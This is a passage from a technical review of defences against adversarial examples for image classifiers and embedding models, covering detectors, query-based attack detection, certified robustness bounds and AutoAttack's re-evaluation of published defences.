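AEPecker also depends on the attack leaving marks of this kind. An attack that changes every pixel slightly leaves no speckles to fill in. A follow-up, *Exploiting the Sensitivity of L2 Adversarial Examples to Erase-and-Restore* (2020), extends the idea to attacks limited by the L2 norm by erasing pixels at random and inpainting the gaps.

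### Comparing an image with known examples

Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Latent Defence*, check directly whether an image resembles known members of its predicted class. They start with an adversarially trained classifier and attach encoders to its first few layers. A contrastive loss trains these encoders to place images of the same class close together. (The two images in a training pair go through encoders with separate weights, so this isn't strictly a Siamese network.)

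For each new image, the detector finds the 10 nearest training images in each encoder's embedding space and counts those whose class differs from the classifier's answer. If the classifier answers "3" and seven of the ten neighbours are 8s and the rest are 3s, that encoder's score is 7. The detector adds the scores from all the encoders and flags the image if the total exceeds a threshold.

The encoders work best on early layers because the effect of an attack builds up as the image passes through the network. By the last layers, an attacked 8 that the classifier labels as a 3 has an embedding much like that of a real 3.

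Zizzo and colleagues count an attack as defeated if the classifier answers correctly or the detector flags the image. On the SVHN house numbers, adversarial training alone defeated 22.6% of PGD attacks with a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), and adding the detector raised this to 79.7%. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which the classifier had not trained on, the detector raised the figure from 3.2% to 99.4%. But the detector had a false alarm rate of 10.0% on house numbers, compared with 2.0% on MNIST.

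Sim-DNN compares each image with a smaller set of prototypes, which are the most typical training images of each class. Soares, Angelov and Suri, in *Similarity-based Deep Neural Network to Detect Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks*, define the similarity to a prototype at distance d as

S = 1/(1 + d²/σ²),

where σ measures the spread of the data. An image at distance σ has a similarity of 0.5, and one at distance 3σ has a similarity of 0.1. Sim-DNN flags an image when its similarity to the nearest prototype falls far enough below a running average. An attacker could perhaps exploit this by first submitting a series of odd images to drag the average down.

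Soares and colleagues tested Sim-DNN on ImageNet photographs chosen because they are easy to attack. It scored 89.9% on clean images and between 66.1% and 81.1% on attacked ones. Each figure is an accuracy that counts both correct alarms and correct decisions not to raise one, so none gives the false alarm rate separately. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and a more efficient attack related to PGD, none of which targets the similarity score.

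### Comparing an image with a picture of its label

Yang, Gao and colleagues, in *What You See is Not What the Network Infers* (2022), generate the comparison image instead of looking one up. Their detector, ContraNet, gives an image generator the classifier's label and a rough summary of the incoming picture's colours and textures. The generator then produces a picture that has those colours and textures and content that fits the label.

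In one example, an attack makes a classifier label a sign about vehicles over 3.5 tonnes as an 80 km/h speed limit. The generator then produces a speed limit sign, which doesn't look like the sign in the photograph. Given the correct label, it would have roughly reproduced the photograph.

ContraNet compares the two pictures in three ways and refuses to answer if any one of them fails:

- A learned distance, trained on matching and non-matching pairs, does most of the work when the attack is small. Its training included images attacked with PGD.
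- A standard formula for pixel-by-pixel similarity, called SSIM, catches very large changes.
- A separate network rejects generated pictures that look unrealistic, which tends to happen when the label doesn't fit the image.

At a false alarm rate of 5% and a perturbation budget of 8/255, ContraNet caught 92.6% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 and 97.8% on traffic signs. It caught 92.5% of Carlini-Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10 and 99.1% on traffic signs. These checks take a lot of computation because of the generator. On CIFAR-10, ContraNet needs about 17 times as much computation per image as the classifier Yang and colleagues used it to protect.

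### Comparing an image with altered copies of itself

*Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes BEYOND, a detector that needs no stored examples and no generator. It makes 50 copies of the incoming image, with alterations such as rotation and colour changes. It then runs them through SimSiam, a self-supervised encoder that has learned to place altered copies of an image close together.

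Rotating or recolouring an attacked image weakens the attack, because the attacker tuned the change to the exact pixels. The altered copies therefore tend to move back towards the true class, while the original stays misclassified. BEYOND counts how many copies get the label the classifier gave the original, and how many have an embedding close to the original's. It flags the image if either count is too low.

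He and colleagues set both of BEYOND's thresholds using only clean images and never trained it on attacked ones. This is an advantage over AEPecker and ContraNet, whose high scores may come partly from training on similar attacks. At a false alarm rate of 5% and a budget of 8/255, BEYOND caught between 82.8% and 93.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack type. The range on ImageNet was wider, from 61.1% for one-step FGSM to 89.8% for PGD.

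### Attackers who know about the check

All of these detection rates come from attacks designed to fool only the classifier. Four of the detectors were also tested by their designers against adaptive attackers, who had more knowledge. In this table, an attack fails if the classifier still answers correctly or the detector flags the image.

| Detector | What the attacker knew | Images | Budget | Attacks that failed |
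|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEPecker | The classifier and the cleaning step | CIFAR-10 | Few pixels | 93% |
| Deep Latent Defence | Everything, including the training images | House numbers | About 13/255 | 51.3% |
| ContraNet | Everything used to check an image | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 38.1% |
| BEYOND | Everything | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 13.8% |

AEPecker's score looks the best, but AEPecker was tested against the weakest attacker. In the test by Zuo and colleagues, which used only 100 images, the attacker cleaned each image during the attack, checked whether the result still fooled the classifier, and tried again up to ten times if it didn't. The attacker never used the Siamese network's gradients, and Zuo and colleagues leave open whether an attack that includes the detector in its loss function would succeed.

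To evade Deep Latent Defence, the adaptive attack moved the image's embedding towards the centre of the wrong class, so that its nearest neighbours would have the wrong label. Going by Zizzo and colleagues' figures for house-number images, the detector caught about 74% of the ordinary PGD attacks that had fooled the classifier, but only 32% of the adaptive ones.

Yang and colleagues argue that trying to fool ContraNet is self-defeating, because an attacked image must resemble a generated picture of the wrong class to pass the check. If the wrong class is "cat" and the image now looks like a cat, labelling it "cat" is no longer a mistake. They show attacked images that come to look like the target class, and the argument is convincing for very large changes to the image.

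It fails at 8/255, where most attacks got through. A change that small can't turn a CIFAR-10 dog into any of the dataset's cats, because the gap between the classes is more than twice as wide. The successful attacks must have fooled the learned distance, which is itself computed by a neural network and so is vulnerable to adversarial examples. When the attacker targeted all of ContraNet's checks at once, 63.7% of attacks failed, compared with 38.1% when the attacker concentrated on the learned distance. An adaptive test that attacks every part of a defence at once can therefore make the defence look much stronger than it is.

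He et al. also expected attackers to find it hard to pass both checks at once. They argue that getting the altered copies to take the wrong label requires a large change, while keeping the embeddings close together requires a small one. As evidence, they report that the gradients for the two aims conflict at about half of the pixels, but two unrelated gradients would also disagree in sign about half the time. BEYOND did resist attacks well at a small budget of 0.01 (about 2.5/255), where 88.4% of them failed.

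Both groups report far better results when the detector protects an adversarially trained classifier. At 8/255, 89.7% of adaptive attacks failed against ContraNet in this setup, and 94.5% failed against BEYOND. These figures are probably too high. When AutoAttack targeted the same adversarially trained classifier and ignored ContraNet, only 85.0% of attacks failed. For BEYOND with several such classifiers, the figure was between 81.3% and 84.4%. An attacker who knows about the detector can always use an attack that ignores it, so this knowledge shouldn't make the attacker less successful. The adaptive attack must have missed adversarial examples that AutoAttack found, and an attack that combined both methods would probably find more.

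Combining adversarial training with a detector still makes sense, because adversarial training forces the attacker to use most of the budget on the classifier, which leaves less for the detector. Attacks by researchers with no stake in a detector are a harder test.

### Detectors since 2025

BEYOND's main practical drawback is its second encoder. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) calculate that this encoder has almost 12 times as many parameters as the classifier in one of their comparisons. Their detector compares the classifier's layers with each other, so it needs no outside model.

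It does this partly by training small networks, on clean images only, to reconstruct the middle layers' output from the final embedding. If an attack has abruptly changed an image's embedding partway through the network, the reconstruction should not match the earlier layers' actual output. The detector also alters the image slightly and checks whether the classifier's answer changes more than the change in features would suggest.

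Yun and colleagues tested the assumption behind this by comparing clean images with altered versions of them, across 12 combinations of dataset and network. For 87.5% of attacked images, the difference between the two versions grew unusually fast between at least one pair of neighbouring layers. This happened for only 3.6% of harmless alterations. This is good evidence that attacks leave a trace inside the network, although a working detector has a harder task because it doesn't have the clean original. Yun and colleagues also report strong detection on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet under standard attacks, with much less computation than BEYOND.

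Some of this newer work still uses contrastive methods. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) introduces U-CAN, which attaches small networks to a frozen classifier's layers. It trains them with ArcFace, a loss from face recognition that separates classes by the angle between their embeddings, and needs no attacked images. Existing detectors, such as nearest-neighbour lookup, then run on the new embeddings. In tests with FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack at 8/255 and 16/255, U-CAN outperformed three earlier detectors of this kind on F1, a score that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

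Mizrahi and colleagues say that their embeddings become more sensitive to small changes in the image, which makes attacks easier to detect. Designers of robust distances want less sensitivity. But if a small change can push an embedding out of its cluster, an attacker who knows the detector may be able to use another small change to push it into a different cluster.

The latest papers still rely mostly on the classifier's internal signals. *Learning to Verify* (2026) notes that most detectors use a score drawn from the classifier's internal response, and warns that scores based on the output alone, which take less computation, can miss attacks that produce a confident wrong answer. *GraphRectify* (2026) addresses the practical problem that a detector built for one network may not fit its replacement. Its final evaluation, as any current test should, uses attacks designed to fool the classifier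 and evade the detector at the same time.

### Recognising an attack by its queries

A comparing model can also look for signs that someone is preparing an attack. A black-box attacker typically submits thousands of slightly different versions of one image and watches how the answers change, which honest users rarely do.

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) store an embedding of every image that an account submits. They trained the encoder with the contrastive loss to place an image close to altered copies of itself, such as rotated, shifted or brightened ones. For each new query, the detector calculates the average distance to the 50 nearest earlier queries from the same account and raises an alarm if it is below a threshold. A match is therefore suspicious here, as it was for the file names that imitate trusted ones. They set the threshold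 so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would cause an alarm if submitted in random order.

The service closes an account after an alarm, so the number of alarms is roughly the number of accounts an attacker needs. One standard attack took an average of 14,720 queries to produce an adversarial example and set off 288 alarms. Another took 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. Both attacks set off one alarm every 51 queries, which is the fastest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries.

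Chen and colleagues then designed an attack called query blinding against their own detector. The attacker alters each query so that the images look different from each other but should still get the same label. The best version, which used a neural network to make the alterations, succeeded 76% of the time and reduced alarms to 97 per adversarial example.

The learned distance improved detection in this test. A simpler detector that used the distance between raw pixels raised only 12 alarms against the same attack. When the attacker used milder alterations, though, the two detectors performed almost identically.

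The attacker knew how the detector worked but had no access to the encoder, which Chen and colleagues assume the service can keep secret. That assumption is more plausible here than it would be for BEYOND, which uses a published encoder, because an attacker learns about the query encoder only by getting accounts closed. The test is still weaker than one that gives the attacker the encoder as well.

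The cost of an attack may be a better measure of this defence than accuracy. Chen and colleagues estimate that, at the prices then charged for a commercial image service, their best attack would cost about $1,500 per adversarial example if the attacker flushed the stored history often enough to avoid every alarm. Without the defence, one would cost about $20. But an attacker who prepares the image on a substitute model needs no queries, so the detector can't stop that attack.

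Later work found other gaps. *Blacklight* (2020) points out that the detector clears its history after each alarm, so it flags only a small proportion of an attack's queries, and a persistent attacker can continue from other accounts. According to *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), attackers can also tune the size and direction of their steps to keep each query just far enough from the others to avoid detection. The paper proposes looking at how a whole series of queries is related. *AdvQDet* (2024) still compares individual queries but trains the encoder with a newer contrastive method.

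The 0.1% false alarm rate also depends on honest users submitting unrelated pictures. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations* (2026) observes that a customer submitting security camera stills sends one near-identical image after another. The detector could easily mistake that customer for an attacker and close the account.

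### The cost of refusing to answer

Each false alarm denies an answer to someone who submitted a clean image. Because attacks are rare in most settings, even a 5% false alarm rate can make most alarms false. If a service received 100,000 images and 100 of them were adversarial, then with ContraNet's results for PGD on CIFAR-10 it would catch about 93 of the attacks and refuse 4,995 clean images, so fewer than one alarm in 50 would be real.

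Reducing false alarms lets more attacks through. Lowering the false alarm rate to 3% cuts ContraNet's detection rate for PGD from 92.6% to 83.6%. The same service would reject about 2,000 fewer clean images but miss nine more attacks. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. Choosing a threshold is even harder when attackers adapt to it.

Some false alarms do little harm, because the classifier would have got the image wrong anyway. These made up about half of Deep Latent Defence's false alarms on MNIST and about 40% on house numbers. Excluding them lowers the false alarm rate on house numbers from 10.0% to 6.0%.

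Yang and colleagues go further and count every such refusal as a correct result. By this measure, ContraNet lowers accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 95.5% to 92.0% for an ordinary classifier, but raises it from 85.3% to 91.7% for an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained classifier makes more mistakes on clean images, and ContraNet turns many of them into refusals, which raises measured accuracy without giving users more right answers.

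The safety of a refusal also depends on what the system does next. A phone can ask for a passcode when it rejects a face, but a self-driving car that refuses to classify a road sign still has to decide whether to stop. The tests also count a flagged attack as a success for the defence, but some attackers may trigger a refusal on purpose, to shut down a border gate or get a rival's account closed.

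## The view that only a proved bound on the distance counts

The detector BEYOND caught most ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10 but few of those designed to evade it. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, say that defences usually work against the attacks of their day until a stronger or better-tuned attack weakens them. A test can show only that certain attacks failed. On this view, a defence needs certified robustness, which is a proof that no change within the perturbation budget, even one found by a future attack, alters the decision.

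### From a bound on the embedding to a guaranteed decision

The proof starts from a limit on how far the encoder can move an embedding. Suppose there is a number L, called a Lipschitz constant, such that for every image x and every change δ,

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L·‖δ‖.

A change of size ε then moves the embedding by at most Lε. Let D be the distance from the query's embedding to that of a fixed reference. By the triangle inequality, moving one end of a line by Lε changes its length by at most Lε, so after any attack within the budget the distance lies between D − Lε and D + Lε. With a match threshold t, this gives two guarantees:

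- If D ≤ t − Lε, the pair is certain to remain a match.
- If D > t + Lε, the pair is certain to remain a non-match.

The guarantee doesn't cover pairs whose distance falls between these two limits. If the attacker can alter both images by ε, each embedding can move by up to Lε, and the gap between the limits doubles.

Distances between embeddings of length one run from 0 to 2. With a threshold of 1.0, a budget of 0.2 and an L of 1, the system can guarantee every match at a distance of 0.8 or less and every non-match beyond 1.2 if the attacker alters only the query. If the attacker can alter both images, the limits are 0.6 and 1.4. If L is 10 and the attacker alters only the query, the limits are −1 and 3. No pair has a distance that low or that high, so the certificate is valid but guarantees no decisions.

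The same inequality gives each pair a certified radius, the size of change that it can provably withstand, which is |t − D|/L. A pair at distance 0.7 has a radius of 0.3 when L is 1 and 0.03 when L is 10. (Rescaling the embeddings gains nothing, because L changes with them.)

Ordinary networks change much faster than this. In an example from Brau and colleagues, a standard 56-layer network scores the top class for a CIFAR-10 image 10.2 higher than the second. Changing the image by about 0.07 in the L2 norm reduces that gap to zero, so the gap shrinks roughly 150 times as fast as the image changes.

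A good value for L is also hard to find. The quick method is to multiply together the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch its input. If 20 layers can each stretch by a factor of 1.5, the product is about 3,300, although probably no real image is stretched by the maximum at every layer. Researchers have therefore looked for distances whose L is easy to calculate, or built encoders that keep L small.

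### Learned distances that are weaker than plain distance

The easiest case is a learned distance with no neural network. A Mahalanobis distance compares two inputs by

d(x, x′) = (x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′),

where training chooses the matrix M. This amounts to stretching and rotating the inputs and then taking the squared Euclidean distance. A nearest-neighbour classifier can use it to find the closest labelled examples.

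In *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that a learned distance is often easier to attack than plain Euclidean distance. To see how this can happen, suppose each input is a pair of numbers, with a test point at (0, 0), an example of its own class at (1, 0) and an example of another class at (3, 1). Under Euclidean distance, an attacker has to move the test point by about 2.0 before the wrong example is closer. If training gives the first number no weight because it is unreliable, the distance depends only on the second number, and a move of just over 0.5 is enough.

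For a test point x, a same-class example x⁺ and an other-class example x⁻, Wang and colleagues give the exact size of the smallest change that makes x⁻ as close as x⁺:

r = [d(x, x⁻) − d(x, x⁺)] / (2·‖M(x⁺ − x⁻)‖),

or zero if x⁻ is already closer. The numerator is the gap that a triplet loss tries to widen. The denominator measures how quickly an attacker can close it.

Certifying a whole classifier requires a bound over many such triplets. With 11 neighbours and two classes, an attacker must get at least six wrong-class examples into the nearest 11, leaving at most five from the right class. Each of those wrong-class examples must overtake all but five of the right-class ones, so the change must be at least the sixth-largest of that example's triplet radii. The attacker needs six such examples, so the certified radius is the sixth-smallest of these values across all wrong-class examples.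 The bound also holds with more than two classes.

For each training point, the training method, ARML, picks a random nearby example of the same class and one of another class, and adjusts M to increase r. The table gives error rates on MNIST with a single nearest neighbour. Wang and colleagues could calculate the smallest successful attack exactly in this case, so these are true worst-case errors. NCA and LMNN are standard ways to learn a Mahalanobis distance, and LMNN explicitly pushes other classes away by a margin.

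| Distance | Clean | L2 change of 0.5 | L2 change of 1.0 | L2 change of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Euclidean | 3.3% | 11.2% | 27.4% | 52.1% |
| NCA | 2.5% | 14.0% | 45.2% | 83.9% |
| LMNN | 3.2% | 64.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| ARML | 2.4% | 8.9% | 22.2% | 45.5% |

LMNN's result is strong evidence against relying on separation alone, since no weakness in the attack can explain it. NCA and LMNN were also less robust than plain distance on four of the other five datasets, all except Splice, where plain distance misclassified 32% of clean inputs. ARML had the lowest errors under attack on all six datasets and lost little or no clean accuracy, though its lead over plain distance on MNIST was only about five points at a change of 1.0.

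With 11 neighbours, calculating the error exactly takes too long, so each distance has two figures, and the true error lies between them. At a change of 1.0 on MNIST, the proof guarantees that ARML's error is at most 27.6%, while an attack that used only the classifier's answers produced an error of 7.7%. For plain distance, the figures are 36.0% and 10.4%.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certified Robustness of Metric Learning*, independently derived the same radius, which they call the adversarial margin. They add a penalty to an existing triplet loss instead of replacing it. The penalty is max(0, τ² − r²) for a correctly ordered triplet, where τ is the radius they want, and τ² for a wrongly ordered one. Training therefore concentrates on the points that are easiest to attack.

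Adding the penalty to LMNN raised the average margin on a small version of MNIST from 0.153 to 0.223, and clean accuracy from 90.6% to 91.2%. On spoken letters, the margin rose only from 0.110 to 0.125. These results are weaker evidence about security than those of Wang and colleagues, because an average margin doesn't show how many inputs are safe at a given budget, and the main robustness tests used random noise instead of attacks.

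### Encoders with a built-in limit

Both methods depend on the distance being measured after a simple stretch of the input. For a deep encoder, the most direct solution is to build every layer so that it can't move two inputs further apart. A layer that only rotates its input, for example, has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a stack of such layers has a constant of at most 1.

In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) built a similarity measure in this way, starting from DreamSim, which combines three large image encoders to estimate how alike two pictures look to people. DreamSim's encoders are transformers, whose attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, so Ghazanfari and colleagues trained a different network, with L = 1, to reproduce DreamSim's embeddings. They then tuned it on human judgements.

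In their test, people saw a reference picture and two variations and chose the variation that looked more similar. The measure has to make the same choice after an attacker alters the reference. Each cosine distance can change by at most ε, so a simple bound is that the gap between the two distances shrinks by at most 2ε. Ghazanfari and colleagues prove a better bound by using the fact that one altered image affects both distances. Their certified radius is the gap divided by the distance between the two variations' embeddings. If the cosine distances are 0.3 and 0.5 and the variations' embeddings are 0.8 apart, the radius is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, compared with 0.1 under the simple bound.

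The next table gives the share of choices that agreed with people, for two settings of the training margin. A choice counts in a certified column only if it is correct and provably safe at that column's L2 budget.

| Training margin | Clean | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 35.4% | 11.2% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 66.4% | 44.9% | 23.5% |

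DreamSim matched human judgements 96.2% of the time on clean images, so the guarantee lowered agreement by more than ten points. But LipSim is far more robust to attack. An improved version of PGD with a budget of 0.5 cut DreamSim's score to 46.3%, while LipSim scored 82.9%. At a budget of 2.0, DreamSim scored 0.9% and LipSim 72.2%.

Judging by its clean score, the LipSim network in that attack was the one trained with a margin of 0.2. The proof covers only 11.2% of its choices at 0.42, yet the attack left 82.9% correct at the larger budget of 0.5. Either the bound is very pessimistic or the attack missed many adversarial examples, and probably both are true to some extent. With a gap of more than 70 points, neither figure is a good estimate of LipSim's real robustness.

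### Averaging over random noise

Randomised smoothing can provide a certificate for almost any encoder, including a transformer. It adds different random noise to each of many copies of an image and averages the encoder's outputs. After a small change to the image, the distribution of noisy copies still mostly overlaps with the original one, so the average can't change much.

The original method averages a classifier's votes. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, average embeddings instead:

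g(x) = E[f(x + noise)],

where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. They prove that if every embedding f produces has length one, then g has a Lipschitz constant of

L = √(2/(πσ²)) ≈ 0.8/σ.

This constant doesn't depend on the encoder's architecture or on the number of pixels. With σ = 1, L is about 0.8. Doubling the noise halves L, but the encoder then has to recognise much noisier images, and the averaged embeddings of different classes tend to move closer together.

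Pautov and colleagues apply this to few-shot classifiers. Let c₁ be the class average nearest to the new image's smoothed embedding and c₂ the second nearest. The smoothed embedding's distance to the boundary between them is

γ = (‖c₂ − g(x)‖² − ‖c₁ − g(x)‖²) / (2·‖c₂ − c₁‖),

and the certified radius is γ/L. If the embedding is 0.6 from c₁ and 1.0 from c₂, and the two averages are 0.8 apart, then γ is 0.4 and the radius with σ = 1 is about 0.5.

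The paper prints this formula with ‖c₂ − c₁‖ squared, which would give γ = 0.5 in the example. The geometry, and the equivalent formula from Wang and colleagues, both require the unsquared distance. The paper's pseudocode also squares the distance. If the program does too, it overstates the radius whenever two class averages are less than 1 apart.

The guarantee is also probabilistic, because no computer can average over every noise pattern. Pautov and colleagues begin with 1,000 noisy copies and add more, up to 500,000, until they can tell which class average is nearest. The method never reached an answer for between 1.2% and 3.8% of test images. On bird photographs, certification took about 0.04 seconds per image with 1,000 copies and 4.7 seconds with 100,000. A network with a built-in limit needs to process the image only once.

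### Certificates for matching images

*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a certificate for image matching. It protects perceptual hashes, compact embeddings that online platforms use to recognise copies of known images, such as re-uploaded banned material. An attacker wants to alter a banned image just enough to avoid a match.

Their system, DualShield, smooths the decision instead of the embedding. It adds noise with σ = 0.10 to both images, compares them, repeats this 5,000 times and takes the majority answer. If p is a cautious lower estimate of the probability of that answer, the certified radius is

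R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Sun and colleagues state the guarantee for changes to the query alone. Their proof would also cover changes to both images, provided that the combined L2 length stayed below R. If the two changes were equal, each could be up to about 0.7R, which is better than the half that the triangle inequality allows.

DualShield also alters each reference image slightly before publication so that later copies match it more robustly. Across eight hashes, the average radius was 0.252 with smoothing alone and 0.299 with both steps.

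Seven of the eight hashes had an average radius of exactly 0.2993. This is the highest value the test could return, because even if all 5,000 comparisons agree, the cautious estimate of p is only 0.9986. The figure therefore reflects the noise level and the number of comparisons more than the quality of the hash. Increasing the number of comparisons to 100,000 would raise the maximum only to about 0.38.

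A radius of 0.3 is tiny for images of this size. A 512 × 512 colour image contains 786,432 numbers, so an L2 change of 0.3 spread evenly over them alters each by less than a tenth of one brightness level out of 255. A change of 8/255 to every number, a common budget in other tests, has an L2 length of about 28. Sun and colleagues' own attacks used budgets of 40, 90 and 180.

The proof stops at 0.3, so the only evidence at those budgets is experimental. Averaged over the three budgets, attacks with full knowledge of the system succeeded 98.6% of the time against the original hashes and 11.8% of the time against DualShield. These results are encouraging, but they warrant the same caution as any other defence's test results.

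### What the guarantees leave out

Supporters of certification can reply that a certified radius is only a minimum, and that better training may increase it. Brau and colleagues cite work on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training data added about 5% to certified accuracy, but each further gain of that size requires another doubling of the data. For large photographs, certificates would have to improve about a hundredfold to cover the budgets that other tests use.

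The loss in clean accuracy varies more. LipSim lost over ten points and ARML lost almost nothing, although ARML's simple distance can't replace a deep encoder for faces. DualShield made SSCD, one of the eight hashes, less robust to ordinary edits such as cropping and rotation, which defeated the match 23.6% of the time, up from 0.5%.

A certified decision can also be wrong, because the certificate proves only that the decision is stable. A system that accepts everyone, for example, never misses a match, but it is useless at a border gate. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a hash called C-PDQ matched every pair of unrelated images at the threshold they used. With DualShield it still had the maximum certified radius, and no attack broke a match.

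Mistakes in software can produce false certificates even when the proof is valid. Brau and colleagues describe flaws in the published code for one certified classifier. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks could find adversarial examples within that distance. A common method of estimating L approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the estimate too low and the certified radius too large.

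The most serious objection for face matching is that attackers don't have to keep the L2 length of their changes small. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) covers physical attacks as well as digital ones. Suppose a pair of patterned glasses covers 5% of a 512 × 512 photograph and changes each colour value there by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. The change has an L2 length of about 60, which is 200 times DualShield's radius, yet a guard might see nothing unusual. This is one reason to agree with *Position* (2025), whose full title states that certified robustness does not yet imply model security.

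However, a Lipschitz bound can apply to more than pixel values, because it needs only some way to measure the size of a change. Brau and colleagues point to a certificate for text that uses the number of edits an attacker makes, and a face-matching certificate could in principle use changes in pose, lighting or the area an object covers. Sun and colleagues tested cropping and rotation only by experiment and leave a proof for such changes to future work.

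## Do the reported gains survive attacks aimed at the defence?

Most of the largest gains did not survive stronger attacks. When independent researchers retested two class-separation losses, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to zero or close to it, and a logit-pairing network for ImageNet did no better. Triplet loss adversarial training kept most of its gain, but the gain was small. All of these defences had done well in their designers' own tests because weak attacks can miss adversarial examples that stronger ones find easily.

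### How a weak attack makes a defence look strong

The most obvious weak test is a transferred attack, which had already made the prototype conformity loss look far stronger than it was. PGD can also fail with full access to the network if it takes too few steps or steps of the wrong size. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested logit squeezing, which is related to logit pairing but needs less computation because it only penalises large logits. On MNIST, their network classified 70.6% of images correctly under PGD with its usual settings. More and larger steps cut this to 39.0%. They then restarted the attack from 10,000 random points around each image and counted the image as misclassified if any run succeeded, which cut accuracy to 5.0%.

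A third problem is that the loss can saturate. PGD normally tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient is

∇L = −(1 − p_y)·∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i·∇z_i,

where z stands for the logits, p for the probabilities computed from them, and y for the correct class. If the network is almost certain of the correct class, then 1 − p_y and all the other probabilities are close to zero, and so is the gradient.

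If the correct class's logit is 12 higher than the next one, the next class has a probability of about 0.000006. PGD can still work with a probability this small because it uses only the sign of the gradient. Multiplying every logit by ten changes none of the network's decisions, but it raises the lead to 120 and lowers the probability to about 10⁻⁵². That is too small for the single-precision numbers that neural networks commonly use, so the computer rounds it to zero and PGD has no gradient to follow. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. The defence's gradient was zero at almost every pixel, and dividing its logits by a constant made PGD much more effective.

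Saturation is one form of gradient masking. Another occurs when a network's output jumps abruptly as the image changes, because the gradient at one point doesn't show where the next jump is. This happens with k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Its designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy. Croce and Hein reduced this to 20.4% with an attack that uses no gradients, and to 8.0% when they gave that attack more queries and restarts (on a sample of 500 images).

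### What AutoAttack does

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that nobody has to choose settings for each new defence. It runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail. The first, APGD-CE, raises the cross-entropy loss over 100 steps as PGD does, but it begins with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far. The second, APGD-DLR, adjusts its steps in the same way but uses a loss that doesn't saturate when the network's outputs are rescaled, and targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The fourth, Square Attack, needs only the network's output scores. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries.

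In its basic form, the loss in the second attack is

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 12, 8 and 4, and the first belongs to the correct class, the loss is −4/8 = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by ten gives −40/80, which is the same.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic networks. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight.

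Using several attacks matters because each can fail badly on some network. At worst, APGD-CE alone overestimated robust accuracy by 89 points compared with the best of the four attacks, Square Attack by 70 and FAB by 59. APGD-DLR's largest overestimate was less than 12 points.

### Class separation and triplets under AutoAttack

The table gives results for three comparison-based losses and for plain adversarial training, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. "Reported" is the figure that Croce and Hein took from the original paper for comparison.

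| Training | Reported | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Triplet loss adversarial training | 50.03% | 49.65% | 47.44% | 47.91% | 56.98% | 47.41% |
| Max-Mahalanobis with adversarial training | 55.0% | 57.07% | 43.50% | 44.06% | 49.73% | 43.48% |
| Prototype conformity | 32.32% | 8.16% | 1.13% | 0.71% | 33.91% | 0.28% |
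| Max-Mahalanobis alone | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

The prototype conformity network's accuracy under attack fell from the reported 32.32% to 0.28%. This was presumably a version without adversarial training, since Mustafa and colleagues reported much higher figures with adversarial training. Most of the drop came from APGD-CE, which uses the same kind of loss as the usual PGD attack, so the network's gradients were still useful to an attacker and the original test had not used them well enough.

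The Max-Mahalanobis network is a clearer case of gradient masking. APGD-CE left its accuracy at 89.48%, while APGD-DLR reduced it to zero. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, also did far better than APGD-CE, which shouldn't happen if the gradients are informative. The geometry of the loss probably explains this. The class centres are about 14.9 apart, so if the logits are the negative squared distances to the centres, an image at its own class's centre has a logit for that class about 222 higher than any other. At that point the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. Pang and colleagues had adapted their attacks to the new loss, which may be why they reported 31.4% accuracy rather than something near 90%, but their attacks still missed the remaining adversarial examples.

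Wide gaps between classes interfered with the test more than they hindered an attacker. Stretching the embedding space can make a model appear protected in an ordinary PGD test when it is still vulnerable.

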